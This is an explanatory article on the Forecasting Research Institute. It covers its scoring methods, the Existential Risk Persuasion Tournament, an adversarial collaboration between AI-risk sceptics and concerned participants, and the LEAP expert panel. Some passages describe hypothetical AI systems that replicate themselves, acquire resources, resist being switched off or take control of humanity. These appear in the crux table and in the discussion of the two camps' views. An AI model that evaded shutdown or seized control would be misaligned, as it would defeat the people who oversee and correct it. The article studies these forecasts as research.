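# The Forecasting Research Institute and its forecasts of AI progress and existential risk

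## The institute and the problem of scoring forecasts about the far future

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a research organisation that collects probability forecasts, mainly about artificial intelligence and about threats to humanity such as pandemics and nuclear war. The psychologist Philip Tetlock founded it in 2022 with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, now its chief executive. FRI puts its questions to specialists, to people with a record of accurate forecasts and, lately, to AI models. It publishes each group's forecasts, how far the groups disagree and, once the outcome is known, which group was closer. The outcomes of many questions will not be known for decades, if ever, so much of the thinking behind the institute concerns how to reward a careful forecast that nobody can yet check.

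### From Tetlock's experts to a new institute

According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would follow it. He collected testable political and economic predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see whether they came true. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the experts had barely beaten chance.

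Tetlock's next large undertaking, the Good Judgment Project, entered government-funded tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, mostly ones due within about two years, and were scored once the outcomes were known. Tetlock called the people with the best scores superforecasters, regardless of their credentials. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says the project showed that ordinary people could match experts in some domains and perhaps beat them. Because superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions, those records provide little direct evidence of skill at forecasting the year 2100.

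Tegan McCaslin (2022) introduced FRI on 13 December 2022 in *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)*. Tetlock's group had already run a tournament on questions about the far future, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The six core team members were Tetlock, Karger, Rosenberg, McCaslin, Michael Page and Zachary Jacobs. Tetlock was chief scientist, and Harford now gives Tetlock's title as president. Karger is research director. McCaslin described the earlier tournaments as a proof of concept, run under conditions that gave clean evidence about forecasting itself but little guidance on how to use it. FRI would work on gaps in the science, such as how to forecast improbable events and outcomes nobody can observe, and on making forecasts useful to decision-makers.

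Most of the publicly recorded funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It supported Tetlock before FRI existed. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* (2016) records $500,000, and its *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* (2021) records a further $275,000 to plan a large tournament. FRI's first funding was two grants totalling $6,305,675 over three years, which Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* (2022) dates to December 2022, the month of the announcement. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (2025) recommended another $10,080,000, also over three years.

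Open Philanthropy also gave smaller sums for single projects. It gave $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, the series of surveys now called LEAP (*Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*), and $100,000 for a test of AI forecasters, now called ForecastBench (*Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark*). It also gave $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagree about AI risk and awarded a $75,000 prize for the write-up of the XPT. Together with the larger awards and $60,000 that Good Ventures lists for a study of accuracy in past competitions, these awards to FRI total about $17.8 million. FRI's report on the XPT also thanks the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund.

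### Why an ordinary tournament fails

A forecasting tournament needs a scoring rule, and a common choice is the Brier score: the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had the event not happened, she would have scored 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some authors add the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

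Under this rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

Forecasting tournaments depend on answers arriving while they still matter. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that tournaments are therefore poorly suited to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). A forecast about 2050 cannot be scored until 2050, too late for the forecaster to learn from it and probably too late for a government to act on it. The delay may also make the forecasts worse. Tetlock's earlier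 work suggested that people who do not expect their forecasts to be checked soon make bolder predictions and rely more on their favourite theory.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%, a tenfold disagreement that could determine how much a government spends on prevention. If the catastrophe does not occur, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. That difference is too small to detect amid the random variation in scores on any ordinary set of questions, and there have been too few near-extinctions to average over. Karger concedes to Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so estimates of such risks may be too high or too low.

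A prize for accuracy gives forecasters no incentive to report their true estimate of the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid if it happened. A forecaster who cares only about her prize will consider only the futures in which she is alive to collect it. Extinction has not happened in any of those futures, so she would score best by forecasting 0%, whatever she believes.

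The obvious escape is to ask about nearer events that bear on the distant one. But most nearer events bear on it weakly, and somebody has to choose. Karger and colleagues propose a measure for choosing, the evidence ratio. Forecasters estimate the probability of the distant outcome X twice, once assuming that the nearer event A happens and once assuming that it does not:

evidence ratio = |mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| ÷ average spread of answers within the two cases

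The spread is the standard deviation across forecasters, and the full formula adds a small constant to the denominator. Suppose forecasters on average give an AI catastrophe a 12% chance if AI passes a certain test by 2030 and a 4% chance if it fails. If the standard deviation in each case is 4 percentage points, the ratio is 2. The ratio is close to zero for whether the Red Sox win the World Series, the report's example of a useless question. A high ratio shows that forecasters *think* the nearer event is informative. They may be wrong about that too, and the ratio doesn't measure whether they are.

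### Reciprocal scoring

For the distant question itself, Karger and colleagues change the target. Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It works like this:

1. The organisers choose people with strong records of accuracy and split them at random into two teams, with rules to prevent collusion.
2. Both teams receive the same question, for instance the probability that an engineered pandemic kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050.
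3. The members of each team give their own probabilities and also predict the other team's median, its middle answer.
4. Once both teams have answered, the organisers score each prediction against the actual median.

Suppose the five members of Team B answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%, so their median is 3%. A member of Team A who predicted 4% has a squared error of (0.04 − 0.03)² = 0.0001, and a teammate who predicted 15% has a squared error of 0.0144. Both learn their scores within days. The median would still be 3% if the Team B member who answered 20% had said 90%. This protects the target from wild answers, but it also prevents a lone dissenter with excellent reasons from changing it.

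John Maynard Keynes described a similar idea when he compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick, so a shrewd entrant ignores her own taste and guesses everyone else's. Rewarding people for predicting others' answers might encourage herding if the crowd is arbitrary, so Karger and colleagues rely on the choice of crowd. If the people on the other team are good forecasters trying to get the answer right, and a forecaster can't learn their opinions in advance, the most promising way to predict their answers is to study the question and answer it independently.

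Honest effort is then an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense, meaning that neither team can do better by changing strategy alone. But there are other equilibria, in which both teams might score very well by colluding or by settling on a round number with little effort. The organisers have to set ground rules that make these strategies impractical, and the method breaks down if either team suspects the other of taking shortcuts.

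Karger and other co-authors tested the method in 2021. According to the 2022 report, forecasters asked to predict one another's predictions, known as reciprocal forecasts, were often as accurate as those asked to predict reality, and the two kinds of forecast correlated highly when they concerned the same date. This is encouraging, but such an experiment can show little more, because comparing accuracy requires questions with known answers. Applying the result to 2050 is an extrapolation. Karger and colleagues hypothesized that reciprocal forecasts would lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthens, because quick feedback keeps people careful, but they wrote that no one yet knew how fast the link would fade.

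The main objection is that reciprocal scoring can reward shared errors. If both teams put a risk at 3% for the same bad reason, their members predict each other accurately and score well without learning anything about the risk. A forecaster who notices the mistake and gives a different estimate scores worse. Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth. They call reciprocal scores a silver standard, compared with the gold standard of real outcomes, and would trust them only where they are shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict events that do resolve.

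Their safeguards mostly tie the method back to such events. Every reciprocal question about a distant risk would sit in a portfolio with short-range indicators that the organisers can score in the normal way. Teams would also exchange explanations and earn credit for how much these improve readers' accuracy. If an explanation moves a reader from 30% to 50% on an event that then happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the explanation earns 0.24. An explanation loses points if it persuades readers but makes them less accurate.

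Advice on policy is the least protected against error. The teams estimate how much a measure would lower a risk if a government adopted it immediately, but nobody can observe the same world both with and without the measure. Karger and colleagues therefore propose improving the inputs to these estimates. The teams would start from the forecasts and explanations that did best in earlier rounds, and predict each other's estimates one causal step at a time to show where they disagree. This should catch careless reasoning, but not a misconception about the 2040s that both teams share and that makes no difference to anything in the 2020s, which is the kind of error one would most worry about with a new technology.

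### The dispute over money and influence

A sound forecast can still fail to influence decisions. In 2024, Rodriguez and Harris suggested to Karger that forecasting is a fun game with little practical use, and he partly agreed. He said governments rely on weather and economic forecasts all the time, but there is less evidence so far that probabilities from online crowds, or even from panels of experts, are useful. Policymakers find a bare number from strangers harder to act on than an analyst's explanation of causes.

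Marcus Abramovitch made the case more forcefully in April 2026 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose donors have funded much of this work. He had spent about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), he estimated that the movement had put nearly $100 million into forecasting of all kinds. He contrasted forecasting with causes that have gotten hens out of cages or saved some 200,000 lives from malaria, and could find no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters. He compared the field to cryptocurrency, a tool in search of a problem, and suspected that forecasting survives because effective altruists enjoy it. His complaint that the money goes to platforms rather than to teams working on important questions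 fits FRI poorly, because FRI pays experts and forecasters to answer chosen questions.

Rosenberg replied at length in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026). He wrote that FRI has informed decisions on AI companies' capability scaling policies (their rules for which safeguards must be in place as models grow more capable), advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. He said confidentiality prevents him from giving details. His best public example concerns the XPT, whose participants expected AI models to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years but disagreed about AI's effects for reasons other than progress on those benchmarks. According to Rosenberg, this finding helped prompt Open Philanthropy's call for better benchmarks. He also pointed to citations in the International AI Safety Report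 and elsewhere, and argued that FRI should be compared with think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are just as diffuse.

He also conceded that the impact of forecasting research was "far from the dream" he had long had for it. He had been underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress, and he acknowledged that FRI had not yet identified which experts to trust.

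One commenter under Abramovitch's post objected that it is not enough to say that forecasts informed a policy, since nobody had shown that their influence was beneficial. Another, under Rosenberg's reply, thought FRI's advice might have made company policies worse, because superforecasters in the XPT put the risk of extinction from AI so low. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

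The public evidence favours Abramovitch on the narrow point. Citations show only that people read the forecasts, outsiders cannot check the confidential cases, and the one organisation that Rosenberg can describe as having changed course was FRI's largest known funder. However, most policy research would also fail Abramovitch's demand for countable results, and the absence of public proof is weak evidence about advice that FRI gave in private.

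Before the argument began, the funder, Coefficient Giving, had already decided to wind down its dedicated Forecasting Fund. Its *Request for Proposals* carries a notice of the decision dated 25 February 2026, and the fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls "key" forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. This is consistent with a point on which Rosenberg and one of his critics agreed, that because most of FRI's money has gone into AI forecasting or automating forecasts, donors should weigh it against the other things they could fund to make AI go well.

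## What happened when experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) lasted from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts, who worked on AI, on biological or nuclear threats or on existential risk in general, and 89 superforecasters. They faced 59 questions, some about catastrophe and extinction by 2100 and many about nearer events, and went through them in four stages:

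1. Each participant worked alone, giving probabilities and writing down reasons.
2. Experts joined teams of experts, superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and the members compared notes.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each merged team read another team's summary of its forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise their own forecasts one last time.

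The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions and offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other people's forecasts accurately.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (July 2023) gives the overall medians, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the medians for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

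| Median risk by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

These are views from 2022. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratios between their estimates were similar for the two risks. AI experts gave a probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. For extinction from nuclear war, the experts' probability was about seven times as high (0.55% against 0.074%), according to figures readers took from the full report. Participants who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates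 for the others, so some of the disagreement about AI may be a more general disagreement about how fragile humanity is.

When FRI asked the superforecasters to suppose that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, to 1%. The superforecasters and the experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

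Months of argument hardly changed these numbers. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament. Ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities in proportion to the evidence, should have moved towards each other as they shared what they knew. The researchers suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and that this became easier the longer it would be before they could be proved wrong. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

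The extreme long-range forecasts could reflect honest disagreement about what AI will do after 2030. On 45 nearer-term indicators, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising degree, as they might if they had similar expectations up to 2030 and different ones afterwards. Overestimating everyone else's worry is harder to excuse, because it is a mistake regardless of who turns out to be right about AI.

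FRI also found that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weaker evidence for low estimates than it sounds, because someone whose own opinion is close to the middle of the crowd will find it easier to guess where the middle is.

### Objections to the tournament

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, since spending months debating existential risk with strangers is a stranger choice for a working scientist than for a habitual forecaster. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have worried about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. FRI acknowledges in its report that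 the experts who signed up do not represent their fields, so it is risky to quote 3% as what AI experts thought in 2022. The unrepresentative sample matters less to the finding about persuasion, because these experts had good reason to argue for concern and the superforecasters still did not accept their case.

Perhaps nobody made the case properly. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and their notes looked hastily written. Another participant doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. Peter McCluskey, whose complaint Rosenberg and colleagues quote, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though FRI's description of the sample does mention well-published AI researchers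 from leading laboratories. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research papers, reviewed the working paper. It later used the AI model Claude to compare that version with the journal article. According to that comparison, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but several of their major suggestions were not adopted, including a request for more statistical metrics and inference.

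In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered with a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds, which is 750,000 times lower. The format may not explain all of this difference, because the examples of other probabilities shown with the question could also have affected the answers. But answers that can change this much with the question's presentation are unlikely to reflect settled beliefs.

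An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. FRI had also begun a project on forecasting low probabilities. The critic who had raised the problem agreed that the effect would be smaller, but replied that even if superforecasters' answers fell a thousandfold instead of a millionfold, the estimates would look completely different.

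The critic is right that the effect of question wording needed testing on the experts and superforecasters themselves. Until someone tests it, the absolute levels deserve less trust than the comparison between the groups. If a change of wording divided everybody's answer by ten, the estimates of extinction risk from AI would fall from 3% to 0.3% for the experts and from 0.38% to 0.038% for the superforecasters, but the experts' estimate would still be about eight times as high.

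### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

FRI responded more fully to the complaints about thin discussion by running another study with fewer people and one subject. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and it took place in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and argued their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI began looking for this second group by taking recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Since FRI picked the participants for their disagreement, the initial gap between the groups is weak evidence about opinion elsewhere.

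FRI paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics read an introduction to the case for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

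The two groups disagreed about the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrow enough to exclude a future in which AI systems take control and keep billions of people alive without power over their own affairs. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% partly because they had come to think such futures were more likely. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the definition on similar grounds, saying he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome in general.

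However, the definition doesn't account for most of the gap. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%.

| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
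| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, but the individual forecasts make it doubtful that the groups converged. Each group had 11 people, so its median was one person's forecast. In the concerned group, the same participant gave the median forecast before and after, and lowered it from 25% to 20% because people had begun to take AI risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were reacting to it. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave reasons of this kind. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

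The two sides seemed to understand each other. In a closing survey, each participant listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists matched well. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and the sceptics could explain why an AI with almost any goal might want resources and resist being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the theory that more engagement would bring agreement, though they allow that some deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

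Other adversarial collaborations have had more success, at least by the participants' own account. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had run studies together and could look at the results, while FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and the news.

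### What a crux is worth

Participants and staff also looked for future events that might settle the disagreement if argument did not. They came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger risk. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and put four through a more careful round of about an hour each. All but one would resolve by around 2030.

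For every crux C, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the risk of catastrophe if it did. Together with their overall risk, this fixes what they must think if it does not happen. FRI then calculated the value of information, which measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer:

value = P(C) × D(risk if C, current risk) + P(not C) × D(risk if not C, current risk)

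D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. Here it is the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome) if she replaces her old estimate p with the better-informed estimate q.

Suppose someone gives a crux a 20% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. Her current risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 4%. With logarithms to base 10, which reproduce the report's own examples, the calculation goes as follows:

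- If the crux happens, she moves from 4% to 10%, and D = 0.10 × log(0.10 ÷ 0.04) + 0.90 × log(0.90 ÷ 0.96) = 0.0146.
- If it does not, she moves from 4% to 2.5%, and D = 0.025 × log(0.025 ÷ 0.04) + 0.975 × log(0.975 ÷ 0.96) = 0.0015.
- The value is 0.2 × 0.0146 + 0.8 × 0.0015 = 0.0041.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI divides it by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the risk at 4%, that value is 0.0729, so this crux provides 5.6% of the most she could learn. A question whose answer would not change her forecast has no value, however dramatic it sounds. FRI's published data and code, *adversarial-collab*, include a sceptic called Eve (all the names are aliases), who gave a set of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance. She put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not they happened, so the question's value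 was zero.

The 5.6% is close to what FRI found in practice. The best crux was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. Both figures are probably too high, because picking each person's best result from a long list of mostly hurried answers favours lucky ones.

The table gives group medians for some of the notable cruxes. "Risk" is the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens.

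| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
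| Two major powers are officially at war for a year or more | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned participants would learn most from whether alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, changed theirs. The median sceptic would ignore those researchers completely, and sceptics would learn most from superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would respond this way mainly because they would assume something had happened to convince sensible people, and less because they wanted to conform.

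A crux can be informative to each side and still push them apart, so FRI also estimated how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap between one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question by this measure was the one about replication and shutdown, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would settle. In the median pair for this question, Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and Yael, a concerned participant, at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities by the end of 2030, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, which would widen the gap. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4%. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on balance they could expect their gap of nearly 23 percentage points to shrink by about one point, or roughly 5%. The question about alignment researchers would widen the gap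 between its median pair by about 10%.

Events before 2030 might still settle much of the disagreement despite these results, because FRI never asked how people would react to several surprises at once. The small changes people expected in their forecasts are also partly a matter of logic, because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%.

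People may also be poor judges of how they would react. FRI asked the concerned group twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. Their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% in their quick answers, well above their starting point, but 17% after about an hour's thought, well below it. Most of the group had also said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them during the study because of growing political attention to AI. When FRI resampled its 11 sceptics to see how much of their ranking of cruxes was due to chance, the order of most of the cruxes turned out to be noise.

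Even some remarkable events would barely change either group's views. The mathematical question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, with a panel to judge whether AI had supplied the key pieces of a solution. The sceptics thought such a solution twice as likely as the concerned group did, but the median sceptic expected it to leave their forecast at 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The median concerned participant expected a solution to make them slightly less worried. The question about replication and shutdown runs until the end of 2030.

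### The longer view

The two groups already agreed that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, including when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, with three sceptics saying never.

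Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics and perhaps a decision not to deploy the most powerful systems widely. They put the chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 but not be widely used at 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. They also saw no reason why an AI's goals should favour human extinction when so many other goals are possible. The concerned participants replied that an AI pursuing almost any goal might remove humans as a threat or use up the resources they live on.

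The gap narrowed when FRI extended the deadline to 3023 and asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population, or AI leaving the typical person's well-being below 4 out of 10.

| At least one bad outcome from AI (medians) | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

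80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with this result, that even some sceptics see a real chance of disaster within 1,000 years. It suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. Still, these numbers are the hardest in the study to check, and the sceptics' medians for the separate periods add up to about 40%, not 30%. Medians need not add up, but a ten-point difference is as large as the remaining gap between the camps.

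Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to habits of reasoning that have little to do with AI. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that this species would survive alongside something more intelligent than itself. According to one concerned participant, sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group does the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With four steps at 50% each, the sceptics' method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned group's gives 94%.

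Neither list is obviously the correct one, and FRI does not know why people choose one or the other. Its staff noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, so personality may play a part. Most of the cruxes will have answers in 2030. FRI expects those answers to show which camp was better at forecasting AI over several years, but leaves open how much that should count in favour of that camp's estimate for 2100.

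## What surveys of experts say about AI progress and risk

In June 2025 FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a broader group of experts than the XPT did. FRI asks the same people new questions about once a month and will continue for at least three years. At launch the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. FRI also runs one-off surveys on narrower subjects, including one on biological risks from large language models, published in July 2025, and one in 2026 on AI's effects on the economy.

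### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how FRI sought the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. FRI drew up lists from four communities. The computer scientists were heavily cited or had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists included people who study AI and new technology. The industry list covered contributors to leading AI models and staff at well-funded AI companies, and the policy list covered researchers at prominent institutions. FRI also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

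About 4,000 people were on the four expanded lists, and 280 of them (7%) had completed at least one survey. The share was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. To correct for this, FRI weights the answers so that the panel resembles the original lists in observable characteristics, which hardly changes the main results. But weighting can't correct for traits that the lists don't record, such as how much someone already worries about AI.

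The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and FRI ties their pay to their accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough. For most quantities they give a range as well as a central estimate, so FRI can distinguish each expert's uncertainty from disagreement among experts.

Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty within individuals made up 49% of the variation in forecasts across LEAP's first three surveys, and disagreement between them made up 51%. A policymaker who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half of the uncertainty. A panel would have nearly the same split if half its members centred their forecasts on 10%, the other half centred theirs on 20%, and each member's own uncertainty had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance within each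 person would be 5² = 25. The variance between people would also be 25, because each group's central forecast would be 5 points from the panel's average of 15%.

The experts sometimes disagree widely. A quarter of them expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the panel's four professional communities, though they may have missed one because so few of the invited industry staff took part. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall, and the public expected less than experts on most questions.

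### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

LEAP's first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. A moderate scenario lies between them. In November 2025 FRI reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

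FRI had actually asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the progress made. Yarrow Bouchard pointed this out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), noting that a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not give his probability of winning. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal then showed how much the share of panelists choosing a scenario could differ from the scenario's probability.

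Take a panelist who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% to say so even if it doesn't. She should answer:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%

This is her best answer because FRI scores the question by squared error, which rewards forecasting the average outcome. If FRI scored it by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

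If a panelist with the same opinion of her colleagues answers 23%, she must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. If she instead expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, an answer of 23% means she thinks the chance is 23%. Readers therefore can't convert the published average into a probability of rapid progress without knowing what the panelists think of one another.

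Many panelists probably never made this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread it. Some answers are probably ordinary probabilities and others are predicted shares of the panel, and nobody can tell which are which.

FRI corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, so FRI could never score a direct question, while it can count the panel's votes and reward accurate predictions. Reciprocal scoring rests on similar reasoning. Karger added that the question separates a panelist's own views from the panel's, so a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict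 what the others will say. He also said that the error had no large effect on the results because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

titotal accepted that the other results stood, but replied that only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and that this was the one people most wanted answered. Asking about the panel also fails to isolate what a panelist believes about AI. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel could give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that FRI can score. FRI's need for a scorable question is real, but it doesn't explain why the direct question was missing, and including it would have cost panelists little time.

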